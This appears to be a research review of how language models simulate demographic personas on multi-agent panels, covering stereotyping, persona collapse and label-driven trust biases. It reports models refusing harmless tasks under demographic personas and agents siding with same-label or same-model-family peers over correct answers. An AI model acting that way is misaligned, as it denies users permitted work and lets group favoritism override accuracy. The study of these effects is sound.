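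Newer collections have added safeguards. After removing near-duplicates and capping the number of profiles in each category, *PersonaFactory* (2026) kept 743,010 profiles from 177 countries. As with Persona Hub, this adds variety but doesn't necessarily keep groups in their real proportions. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, and samples the synthetic ones using explicit rules about which traits depend on each other and which are compatible. This could prevent some of the errors in the Korean profiles, although a strict compatibility rule might also exclude real people with unusual combinations of traits.

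### Why a balanced collection can still leave people out

A panel uses only a handful of profiles, so a group can be missing from it even when the collection is perfectly balanced. If a share p of the profiles carries some viewpoint and a developer draws n profiles at random, the chance that none of them carries it is

P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of profiles with the viewpoint | Absent from a panel of 5 | Absent from a panel of 10 | Profiles needed for a 95% chance of including it |
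|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 149 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |

Suppose 5% of the city's riders speak little of the local language, but only 2% of the profiles describe such riders. A five-agent panel would then have a 90% chance of including none of them. Raising their share of the profiles to 5% would lower that chance to 77%. The correction is worthwhile, but most of the problem comes from the panel's small size.

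Over 100 random panels from the corrected collection, these riders would hold about 25 of the 500 seats, which matches their 5% share, but about 77 of the panels would include none of them. If four groups each made up 5% of the collection, fewer than one panel in a thousand would include all four. Allocating seats in strict proportion is even worse for a small group, because 5% of five seats is a quarter of a seat, which always rounds to zero.

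Representative sampling is meant to give each group its correct share, while inclusive sampling only requires that each group be present. Reserving one of the five seats for a group that makes up 5% of the riders would be a poor way to estimate riders' support for a fare increase, but it suits a search for ideas.

Paglieri and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole collections of profiles, between density matching, which reproduces how common each kind of person is, and support coverage, which tries to span the full range, including rare kinds. They favor coverage, partly because a developer can resample a broad collection to get the right proportions, but resampling can't add people the collection never included.

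The percentages in the table describe profiles, which don't map neatly onto viewpoints. The nurse agent might suggest signs in several languages even if the panel has no such rider, and an agent with that rider's profile might never mention them.

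## How a model turns a profile into a stereotype

Even if the five profiles on the bus panel represented the city's riders perfectly, the agents' answers would depend on what the model associates with each profile. Those associations can lead to two opposite failures. In caricature, the model exaggerates what sets a group apart, as when a wheelchair-user agent proposes only ramps. In flattening, personas that should differ give the same answer, as when the student and nurse agents both ask for more frequent buses.

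Suppose three riders each have three concerns, and one agent stands in for each rider:

| Rider | Real concerns | Agent's ideas under caricature | Agent's ideas under flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Ramps, fares, missed connections | Three about ramps | More frequent buses, a better app, fares |
| Student | Fares, night buses, crowding | Three about fares | More frequent buses, a better app, fares |
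| Nurse | Night buses, safety at stops, missed connections | Three about night buses | More frequent buses, a better app, fares |

The real riders have six concerns, but each simulated panel raises only three. Both panels omit missed connections, crowding and safety at stops, even though the profiles include every rider. Caricature reduces the diversity within each persona, whereas flattening reduces the differences between personas and leaves the panel little better than a set of default agents.

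### How to measure caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature by two properties, individuation and exaggeration. A persona's text is individuated if it can be distinguished from text written without the persona, and exaggerated if it has more to do with the persona than with the topic.

To score the wheelchair-user agent's ideas with their method, one first generates two comparison sets with the same model: ideas about buses from an unspecified "person", and text from a wheelchair user with no topic given. A classifier then tries to tell the agent's ideas from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, one finds the words that distinguish the two comparison sets and uses their embeddings to draw an axis from bus words to wheelchair-user words. Writing c for a set's average cosine similarity to that axis,

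exaggeration = (c(agent's ideas) − c(person on buses)) / (c(wheelchair user, no topic) − c(person on buses))

A score of 0 means that the agent's ideas about buses read like anyone's, and a score of 1 means that they read like general text about being a wheelchair user. If c were 0.1 for the agent, −0.2 for a person discussing buses and 0.4 for a wheelchair user without a topic, the score would be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

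In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 kept to the topic when it wrote about computers and electronics as "a person", but wrote mostly about identity when it did so as a nonbinary person. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature with political and marginalized groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. A question about improving buses is fairly general and uncontroversial, so the bus panel would probably be at risk of caricature.

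The score compares a model only with itself, not with real wheelchair users.

### Experiments on models from 2023

Gupta and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using questions with correct answers, where a persona's identity should make no difference. Their 24 datasets covered subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. They worded the persona instruction in three ways, ran each version three times, and compared every persona with one described only as "Human".

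In the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one, and significantly lower on 23 of the 24 datasets. The religious persona's accuracy in college chemistry was 69% below the "Human" persona's. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no. In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, the output was a refusal to answer that cited a supposed limitation of the persona. The remaining errors looked like ordinary mistakes, which are harder for a user to notice. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little effect.

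The woman persona had the highest accuracy, so the results don't follow every familiar stereotype. They also varied by model. The share of personas that did significantly worse on at least one dataset was 80% with the June version of ChatGPT-3.5, 100% with the November version, and 42% with GPT-4-Turbo.

An agent that refuses to answer contributes no ideas to a panel. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused harmless tasks much more often with demographic personas than without, in 14.68% of cases on average. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

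Liu and colleagues tested opinions instead, using personas that paired one of six labels (liberal, conservative, Black, White, male or female) with a stance from American opinion surveys. The stance was either typical of the group or unusual for it, such as a liberal wanting more military spending. Seven models wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters.

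| Subject of the stance | Statements supporting a typical stance | Statements supporting an unusual stance |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. Unusual combinations matter because many people have one. In the survey data, 44.5% of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

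Profiles with an unusual stance produced less exaggerated text than typical ones (0.114 against 0.146 on a version of Cheng and colleagues' measure). An unexpected trait may reduce caricature when the model keeps to it, but the model is also more likely to drop it. In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 followed the assigned stances best, but its statements for one persona were similar to each other, with an average cosine distance of only 0.186, compared with 0.535 for the most varied model.

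Neither experiment compared the models' text with text written by members of the groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made that comparison with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which of these two sets was more similar to the answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models.

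When models were asked what life is like for a group, the persona with impaired vision was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models and six measures). The same was true in 16 comparisons for the non-binary persona and 23 for the White persona. Asked about immigration, one persona with impaired vision said it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Wang and colleagues argue that because online text rarely records who wrote it, a model learns what "a blind person" is like largely from passages that mention blindness, many of them by sighted people. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of actual Black participants, but this method can't be used for impaired vision because no name signals it.

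In the same experiment, a hundred answers from one persona were less varied than a hundred answers from people with that identity, on nearly every measure and for all four models. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when sorted onto a five-point scale, tended to cover only three points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. They tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, but GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

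Demographic labels also weren't necessary for variety. On questions meant to elicit varied responses, including one brainstorming task, random personas with details such as pets and favorite meals usually produced the widest range.

### Persona collapse in 1,144 personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whole populations of personas rather than single identities. They use the term "persona collapse" for when a model is assigned many different personas but its responses, taken together, vary less than those of real people. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, religion, income, disability, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five personality trait. They then removed contradictory profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, and deliberately kept unusual but possible ones, which left 1,144.

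Eight models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They represented each person's or persona's answers as a point in a space with one dimension per question, and used three measures to describe the cloud of points.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona nearby:

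Coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[distance from person j to the nearest persona ≤ rₖ(j)]

N is the number of people, rₖ(j) is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other human, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Uniformity is about whether the points are evenly spread or sit in clumps. The researchers pick random locations in the region that the personas occupy and measure the distance a from each location to the nearest persona. They also pick random personas and measure the distance b from each to its nearest neighbor:

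H = Σa / (Σa + Σb)

For irregular but unclustered points, a and b are similar and H is about 0.5. In a clumped population, most random locations fall in empty space, so a is large, b is small and H approaches 1.

Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors. On a plane it quadruples them, and each further dimension doubles the number again. The estimate at a point x uses the distances r₁, …, rₖ to its k nearest neighbors:

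Complexity(x) = −[ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(rₗ/rₖ) ]⁻¹, summed over l = 1, …, k−1

The table also gives fidelity, the rank correlation between a persona's assigned trait level and its score on that trait. The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas, divided by the spread within each group.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Fidelity | Cohen's d |
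|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,058 people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
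| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matched people on all three measures of the cloud of answers. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were evenly spread and complex, but they resembled hardly any real person's. Human coverage is 1.00 only because the sample is compared with itself, and a fresh sample of people would score somewhat lower.

Five of the eight models have a complexity between 4.6 and 5.8. That is about what one would expect if they based their answers on the five trait levels in the profile and made little use of the other 21 attributes.

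Extra training for role-play made the populations less like people. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for the CoSER model built on it. Over two stages of training that started from Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and then to 0.38.

### Why faithful personas were extreme

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a Cohen's d above 7. The two numbers are linked by arithmetic. If the low, neutral and high groups are equal in size, have evenly spaced averages and have the same spread, the correlation between assigned level and score is

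r = d / √(d² + 6)

This is the ordinary correlation, but it is close to the rank correlation that Xiao and colleagues used. A d of 1.1 gives a correlation of 0.41, the same as MiniMax-M2-Her's fidelity. Even a d of 2, which personality researchers would call huge, gives only 0.63. A model can get a high fidelity score only if its groups barely overlap, so it has to push their averages apart or make the members of each group nearly identical.

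Qwen3-32B exaggerated the differences between groups and also reduced the variation within them. The reduction must have been large, because averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points, so a d of 13.7 requires a spread of less than 0.3 points within each group.

Xiao and colleagues compare these values with differences between human groups, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the persona groups were defined by the trait being measured. Dividing real people into thirds by their scores on a bell-shaped trait would give a d of about 4.1 between the top and bottom thirds. The five most faithful models had values between 7.7 and 13.7, so they still exaggerated the differences by a factor of roughly two to three.

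Adding more personas didn't fix the problem. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose only a little and clumping got worse. Samples of people, by contrast, quickly approached the values for the full human sample. A new profile adds variety only if the model answers differently for it, and the answers for most new personas apparently fell into existing clumps. The test stopped at 1,100 personas, but it gives little reason to think that drawing on a collection of a billion would help the same model.

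### Moral answers that ignored politics

Conservative and liberal personas did not take opposite sides on the moral dilemmas, as a simple stereotype account would predict they would. Political identity explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance in the answers, depending on the model. Dividing 1,144 answers at random among the four political types in the profiles would explain about 0.26% (3/1,143), so politics had almost no detectable effect.

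Some of this was flattening, in which a model gives different personas similar answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas, and on average it used the equivalent of 1.2 of the five answer options. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 83.7% of the personality items, but it used the equivalent of 4.27 options on the dilemmas. The personas' politics explained no more of its answers than of Qwen3-4B's, so the added variety didn't represent political viewpoints.

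The small effect may have other causes. The dilemmas were disputes between individuals, and the prompt told each persona to judge as an impartial observer, which probably discouraged partisan answers. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, and people's politics may explain just as little of how they judge these dilemmas. Liu and colleagues found their largest stereotype effect on political questions, so the type of question could easily account for the difference.

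On average, 89% of the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. Xiao and colleagues counted keywords, so they would have missed a hint such as a description of a poor neighborhood. If the agents on the bus panel also rarely mentioned age and class, the panel would look diverse but say little about the cost of a ticket.

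There were also outright refusals. HER-32B, for example, declined to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. One reason it gave was that such a temperament might not suit a stable accounting career. This stereotype about accountants would not show up in the variance figures.

### Whether more detail helps

An obvious remedy is to give the model more to work with. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, added attributes to profiles one at a time and measured the distance between the model's internal representations of different personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell at every step:

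| Profile contains | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.38 |
| Also education | 7.55 |
| Also decision style | 6.33 |
| Also background | 5.90 |

If each attribute had a fixed effect, adding attributes should have moved the personas further apart. It didn't, so the attributes seem to interfere with one another. Descriptions of the same attributes gave similar distances at 15 tokens (words or word fragments) and at 2,050, so length wasn't the cause. The choice of attributes mattered more than length, and profiles that combined politics with income were among the worst.

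Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that the distance between personas shrinks more in models trained to follow instructions than in their base models. However, the instruction-trained models started with personas much further apart and ended with them about as far apart as in the base models, or slightly further.

Distances inside a model aren't the same as differences between ideas, so the researchers also tested whether groups of people who disagree strongly remain far apart when a model plays them. The correlations ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o predicting how much people like websites, to 0.30, for a small Qwen model on political opinions. The researchers had selected pairs of groups with especially large disagreements, which narrowed the range and made any correlation harder to find. Even so, the negative values are a poor result for richer profiles.

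Models do a little better with real information about a person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with that person's later answers in 19 new studies. Average accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no personal information. The correlation between predicted and actual answers rose more clearly, from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197 with the full record. The full record helped the model tell people apart, but the simulated answers still varied less than the real ones.

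Most of this evidence comes from American participants. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) built personas from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. It ran 40 of them at a time as separate agents, and also asked the model in a single prompt to estimate how the whole population would answer. The most popular option received 69% of the separate agents' answers but 36% in the single-prompt estimate. In a test on a past national election, the separate agents gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, when it had received 42.6%. The single-prompt estimate was close to the real result, but Özkan thinks the model remembered it.

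Adding a backstory to the Turkish personas lowered the match with real survey answers by 10 to 11 points out of 100 and made the answers even more uniform. In a flight-booking task, model-written backstories helped GLM-5.2, which had responded weakly to the situation without them, but harmed Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Personas that included five of a respondent's actual values predicted that person's other attitudes better than demographics did, by 3.6 points with GLM-5.2 and 2.9 with Qwen. For the bus panel, a few of a rider's real answers would probably be more useful than a page of invented biography.

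### Whether newer models do the same

Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small models, and none of them was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model exaggerated traits the most, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. The three models Özkan tested are more recent, but none of these experiments included the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

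The newer models that researchers have tested don't all behave alike. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) varied the race of AI companions and scored how aggressive and submissive they were. Ministral and Qwen shifted in line with historical stereotypes, but GPT-5-nano departed from that pattern almost entirely. Giving the companion an Asian identity moved scores in opposite directions in different models.

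Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes shift the answers of seven small open models, the newest from the Qwen3.5 series, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In OLMo-3, the first stage of that training strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet gender differences shrank on all three tasks. Using the pattern of changes in one model to predict the changes in another was less accurate, in 40 of 42 pairings, than assuming that training had multiplied every effect by the same amount. Rewording the prompt also altered the pattern in all six models the researchers checked. An audit of stereotyped role-play in one model is therefore weak evidence about a different model, or about the same model with a differently worded persona.

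## Which personas other agents believe

Suppose the student agent on the bus panel proposes a late service and the other agents ignore the proposal. The proposal may have been weak, or the label "student" may have counted against it. A label swap, which attributes the same message to different personas, can distinguish between these explanations. *From Single to Societal*, by Li and colleagues, reports the most thorough test of this kind.

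### An experiment with swapped labels

Li and colleagues tested five gender personas (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four racial personas (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic) on GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. When both agents had a persona, each agent's prompt included its own persona and the other agent's.

In the problem-solving task, two agents answered a graduate-level science question with four options. One started with a correct answer and the other with an incorrect one, each with an explanation. Each agent then read the other's answer and could change its own. The three models had written the starting answers in advance. The researchers dropped questions that every model got consistently right or consistently wrong, which left 455.

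In the persuasion task, one agent started out for or against a claim, such as that police officers should have to wear body cameras, and the other presented a prewritten argument for the opposite side. The researchers removed claims about gender or race, where a persona might directly affect an agent's position, and kept 854 claims.

Every persona started with the same texts, so none could gain influence by writing better ones. Each persona also held the correct answer as often as the incorrect one, and argued equally often for each side.

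To score a single persona, Li and colleagues paired it with a default agent for one round. A persona's trustworthiness is the share of cases in which the default agent switches to its position:

T(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the default agent adopts p's position in case i]

Its insistence is the share of cases in which it doesn't switch to the default agent's position:

I(p) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ 1[p adopts the default agent's position in case i]

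N is the number of cases. Despite its name, insistence measures how rarely an agent gives in, not how forcefully it argues.

In one pair of transcripts, swapping two agents' personas changed the answer they agreed on. Two Gemini agents, a woman and a man, discussed by what percentage the mass of a typical baryon (a particle such as the proton) would fall if a certain symmetry were exact. The woman agent started with the correct option, 99.5–100%, and the man agent with 99.0–99.5%. After three rounds, they agreed on the correct option. The researchers then swapped the persona labels but kept the two starting answers, so the woman agent began with the wrong option, and the pair agreed on that option instead.

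The woman agent's starting answer won in both runs. In the first round of each, the two agents adopted each other's answers, and the woman agent later went back to its original one. A single pair of runs could easily turn out this way by chance, so the averages are better evidence.

### Whom the default agent trusted

Averaged over models and tasks, the most and least trusted personas in a category differed by 6.7 percentage points, and the most and least insistent by 4.7 points. The table gives the highest and lowest trustworthiness values, in percent.

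| Task and model | Least trusted gender | Most trusted gender | Least trusted race | Most trusted race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving, GPT-4o | Man (85.5) | Woman (86.8) | White (80.7) | Asian (85.6) |
| Problem solving, Gemini-1.5-Pro | Man (43.6) | Non-binary (54.4) | White (46.1) | Black (54.5) |
| Problem solving, DeepSeek-V3 | Woman (52.6) | Man (55.2) | White (53.2) | Asian (55.6) |
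| Persuasion, GPT-4o | Man (71.6) | Woman (77.0) | White (66.4) | Asian (78.7) |
| Persuasion, Gemini-1.5-Pro | Man (40.8) | Trans woman (45.6) | White (34.6) | Black (47.5) |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek-V3 | Non-binary (75.9) | Woman (80.4) | White (72.5) | Black (82.1) |

White personas came last among racial personas in all six settings. In persuasion on GPT-4o, they were 9.9 points behind the next racial persona. Male personas came last in four settings but first in problem solving on DeepSeek-V3, where they led female personas by only 2.6 points. With 910 cases per persona, that lead could easily be chance.

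Li and colleagues write in their abstract that personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, are less trusted and less insistent. Their tables support the claim about trust for White personas and mostly for men, but the evidence on insistence is much weaker. In problem solving, White personas gave in most often on Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, but Black personas did on GPT-4o. In persuasion on GPT-4o, Asian personas were the least insistent (30.2%, against 34.6% for White personas). On Gemini, Hispanic personas were the least insistent (64.2%) and White personas narrowly the most (69.1%). Women gave in more often than men in persuasion on both of these models, which fits an old stereotype about women and is the opposite of what the abstract claims.

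Li and colleagues also argue that differences in competence don't explain the gaps, because the personas were about equally accurate when they answered the questions alone. This is convincing for Gemini, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points across genders and trustworthiness by 10.8. It is less convincing for GPT-4o, where accuracy varied by 5.0 points and trustworthiness by only 1.3. Differences in competence can't have affected the trust scores, because the default agent was judging a text that the persona hadn't written. But they could have affected the insistence scores, because the persona's agent had to judge the other answer itself, and a persona that makes a model worse at science could also make it give in at the wrong times.

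### Longer discussions and larger groups

The gaps did not fade over five rounds. By the last round, Black agents persuaded White agents nearly 10 percentage points more often than the reverse on GPT-4o and Gemini. On DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew from 20 points to 24. In problem solving, pairs settled on the female agent's starting answer about 8 points more often than on the male agent's. Because the agents write their own messages after the first round, these gaps combine trust in a persona's label with any effect the persona has on what the agent writes.

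With more persuaders, the gap between Black and White personas on Gemini widened from 10 points to 27. The problem-solving results for larger groups are less consistent. Each group was split evenly between White personas, who began with one answer, and Black personas, who began with another. The table shows how often the groups that reached agreement chose the correct answer, first when the White personas started with it and then, after the slash, when the Black personas did.

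| Model | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7 / 66.7 | 56.7 / 68.3 | 58.6 / 67.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.5 / 67.3 | 68.4 / 58.5 | 71.3 / 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.1 / 76.1 | 62.5 / 74.2 | 67.5 / 73.7 |

On GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a correct answer did better when Black personas held it, regardless of group size. On Gemini, this was true only in pairs. In groups of four and six, the correct answer did better when White personas held it, by 9.9 and 12.8 points. The direction of the bias on Gemini therefore changed with group size, although Li and colleagues conclude that the biases persist across group sizes. A developer can't assume that a bias measured between two agents will favor the same persona in a larger group.

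### Why mainstream personas could still dominate

Li and colleagues found that, between two agents, the same message carried more weight from a Black persona than from a White one in every setting. This is evidence against the version of the filter claim in which mainstream voices crowd out others because of who they are.

Every persona delivered the same texts, so the experiment can't show whether agents favor common opinions over unusual ones, and it isn't evidence that less represented views are safe. The agent with a Black persona may well write the most conventional proposal on the panel, and any extra trust in that agent would then help the conventional view.

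The majority group may also have an advantage, whichever group it is, because agents tend to side with those who share their persona. Li and colleagues found that when both agents had personas, agents adopted the position of a same-persona agent more often than average in 11 of 12 combinations of model, task and category. The difference averaged about 6 percentage points in persuasion and 1 point in problem solving. It was largest for race in persuasion on Gemini, where agents adopted the position of an agent of their own race in 46.0% of cases, compared with 33.7% across all races. The exception was race in problem solving, also on Gemini, where the rates were 58.0% for the same race and 60.5% across all races.

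This favoritism can give the majority an advantage in an unbalanced panel. If the 33.7% is an average over all 16 pairings of the four races, the rate between different races was about 30%. Suppose four agents share a persona and the fifth has another. A proposal from one of the four reaches three agents like its author and one unlike it, and persuades an average of 3 × 0.46 + 0.30 = 1.68 of them. The same proposal from the fifth agent persuades an average of 4 × 0.30 = 1.20. The majority's proposals would persuade 40% more agents, even though no agent was biased against the fifth persona in particular. At GPT-4o's rates for the same task, the advantage would be only about 9%. Such panels are quite likely when a model invents the profiles, as in Amidei and colleagues' study, where 99% of the GPT-4o personas were white.

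The bus panel's five personas all differ, but partial similarity may be enough to make one agent more likely to believe another. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) took profiles from a large American collection and had a model write variants ranging from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". An agent that had answered a question correctly on its own then saw a wrong answer from a similar or a dissimilar persona. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from a similar persona and 30.8% when the identical answer came from a dissimilar one. Agents adopted wrong answers from similar personas more often in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 2.0 to 11.6 percentage points. The difference also appeared in groups where dissimilar peers outnumbered similar ones three to one.

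The effect was larger when two peers disagreed. When those peers were the most similar and least similar personas, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 87.0% if the similar one had the correct answer and 58.0% if the dissimilar one did. This suggests that on the bus panel, another technical persona would be more receptive to the traffic engineer's plan than the nurse would. Across school and university subjects, favoritism was also stronger where GPT-4o was less accurate. It might therefore be stronger on questions with no correct answer, such as how to improve the buses, although Lei and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to creative tasks.

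Models can be more easily swayed by peers that share their group label, even when the label is meaningless. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. The researchers labeled the peers by model family, as human or AI, or as members of "Group Blue" or "Group Green". On average, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases without labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when the peers belonged to the other group. When the peers belonged to the other color group, the models switched in only 4.2% of cases, which stereotypes can't explain because the colors were arbitrary.

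The models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one peer labeled as a member of the other group gave the correct answer (21.4%) than when no one dissented (16.7%). If the same happened with ideas, an outsider's objection on a panel of similar personas could strengthen the majority's position.

The effects mostly disappeared when Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason step by step. The rates fell to 8.1% for the same group and 5.6% for the other, and neither differed significantly from the 6.7% without labels. Lei and colleagues' standard prompts forbade reasoning. In the one-round persuasion test, Li and colleagues likewise had the agent state its position without justifying it, because Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 rarely changed position otherwise. Same-persona favoritism was much weaker in their problem-solving task, where the agents had to explain their answers.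 It is probably weaker still in models that reason at length before answering. But reasoning may not remove every effect of a label, since the racial gaps in persuasion persisted in the five-round debates, where the agents wrote full replies.

Favoritism can also affect whom an agent votes for without changing its answer. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript in which an agent told that it was a "Gemma" model voted for another supposed Gemma as leader, citing their shared label, but kept its own correct answer. In another transcript, an agent with the correct answer voted for a peer from its own model family that had a wrong answer, then adopted that answer a round later. These are single examples, but such favoritism could matter because many panels end in a vote.

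### Judges that favored some marginalized personas

A panel may also use agents as judges that score each idea. In an experiment by Mirza and colleagues, Gemini-1.5-Flash wrote two nearly identical answers for each of a set of everyday scenarios, such as planning a client's fitness program. The researchers attached identity labels to the answers, using ten labels that covered gender, race and religion. Several judge agents, each with its own persona, discussed an answer and scored its creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability from 0 to 10. In one version, the judges saw the same answer under every label, one at a time. In the other, they compared both answers under different labels and chose a winner.

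When judges based on GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3 saw one answer at a time, they scored it higher on all four scales if it was labeled as written by a woman (p < 0.0001). Both models also rated Black and Hispanic authors highly for accuracy and reliability. The p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the differences. In the paired comparisons, no group's win rate on GPT-4o mini was more than 6.25 points from the average. For an earlier trial with a small Llama model, the researchers report total scores, which give a better idea of size. Answers labeled as written by women earned 4,699.5 points for creativity, 17% more than the 4,006.5 for answers labeled as written by men. For quality, the difference was 3%.

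Other results went against minority or marginalized groups. Both models gave atheists low scores for accuracy, GPT-4o mini rated Asian authors relatively low on accuracy and efficiency, and on DeepSeek-V3 Christians won more of the religious comparisons than any other group. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had scored women higher for creativity but men higher for efficiency and quality. Overall, the judges did not consistently favor either mainstream or marginalized groups.

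Mirza and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for earlier biases. Li and colleagues instead compare the low trust in White and male personas with people's growing distrust of elites. Neither team tested its explanation, for instance by comparing a model before and after it was trained to reduce bias. The cause matters because the next round of training could easily reverse a bias that came from training.

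### When the persona writes the argument

Fixed texts isolate the effect of a label, but on a real panel the persona also shapes what an agent writes and how readily it gives in. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, studied these effects with 131 everyday moral dilemmas and 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. For each dilemma, they selected ten pairs of personas that disagreed about who was to blame. Each pair debated for up to five rounds, and the agents rated the blame from 1 to 5 after each turn. Each agent saw the other's argument but not its persona, so it could react to the other's identity only if the argument revealed it.

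The researchers measured how often debates ended in agreement. Among the debates that did, they also measured how often an agent finished with the answer it started with, which they call self-alignment. Self-alignment is the better indicator of influence, because an agent that always gives in will also reach agreement often.

Libertarian personas reached agreement most often and authoritarian ones least. Ideology and personality mattered more than demographics. Open and agreeable personas also agreed more often, but they were easier to persuade. When personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion reached agreement, it was more often on their own original answer. This is probably partly because of the prompts, which told the agreeable persona to put others first but described the disagreeable one as a selfish and arrogant person who is always competing.

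Male personas tended to be more confident and persuasive on GPT-4o, while the opposite held on Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Social class had no clear effect. A developer who worries only about demographic labels could therefore miss a larger source of unequal influence, such as a line in the shop owner's profile that calls him stubborn.

Political personas provide the best support for a version of the filter claim. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran debates among a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, whose simplest profile described it only as an American called Sam. They ran each ten-round debate ten times and used a small model, Mistral 7B, to rate the agents' attitudes from 1 to 7. The Republican agents' attitudes generally shifted toward those of the neutral agent, which was already closer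 to the Democrat. The neutral and Democratic agents' attitudes changed little.

A neutral persona adds almost nothing to the prompt, so its opinions are close to the model's default. That default, rather than trust in a mainstream identity, therefore probably displaced the Republican view. An agent on the bus panel might likewise start with an unusual demand and gradually replace it with what the model would have proposed anyway. But the drift wasn't universal. In the debate on gun laws among agents based on Llama 3.2, the Republican at first moved toward stricter laws, then returned to its original position and opposed them more strongly.

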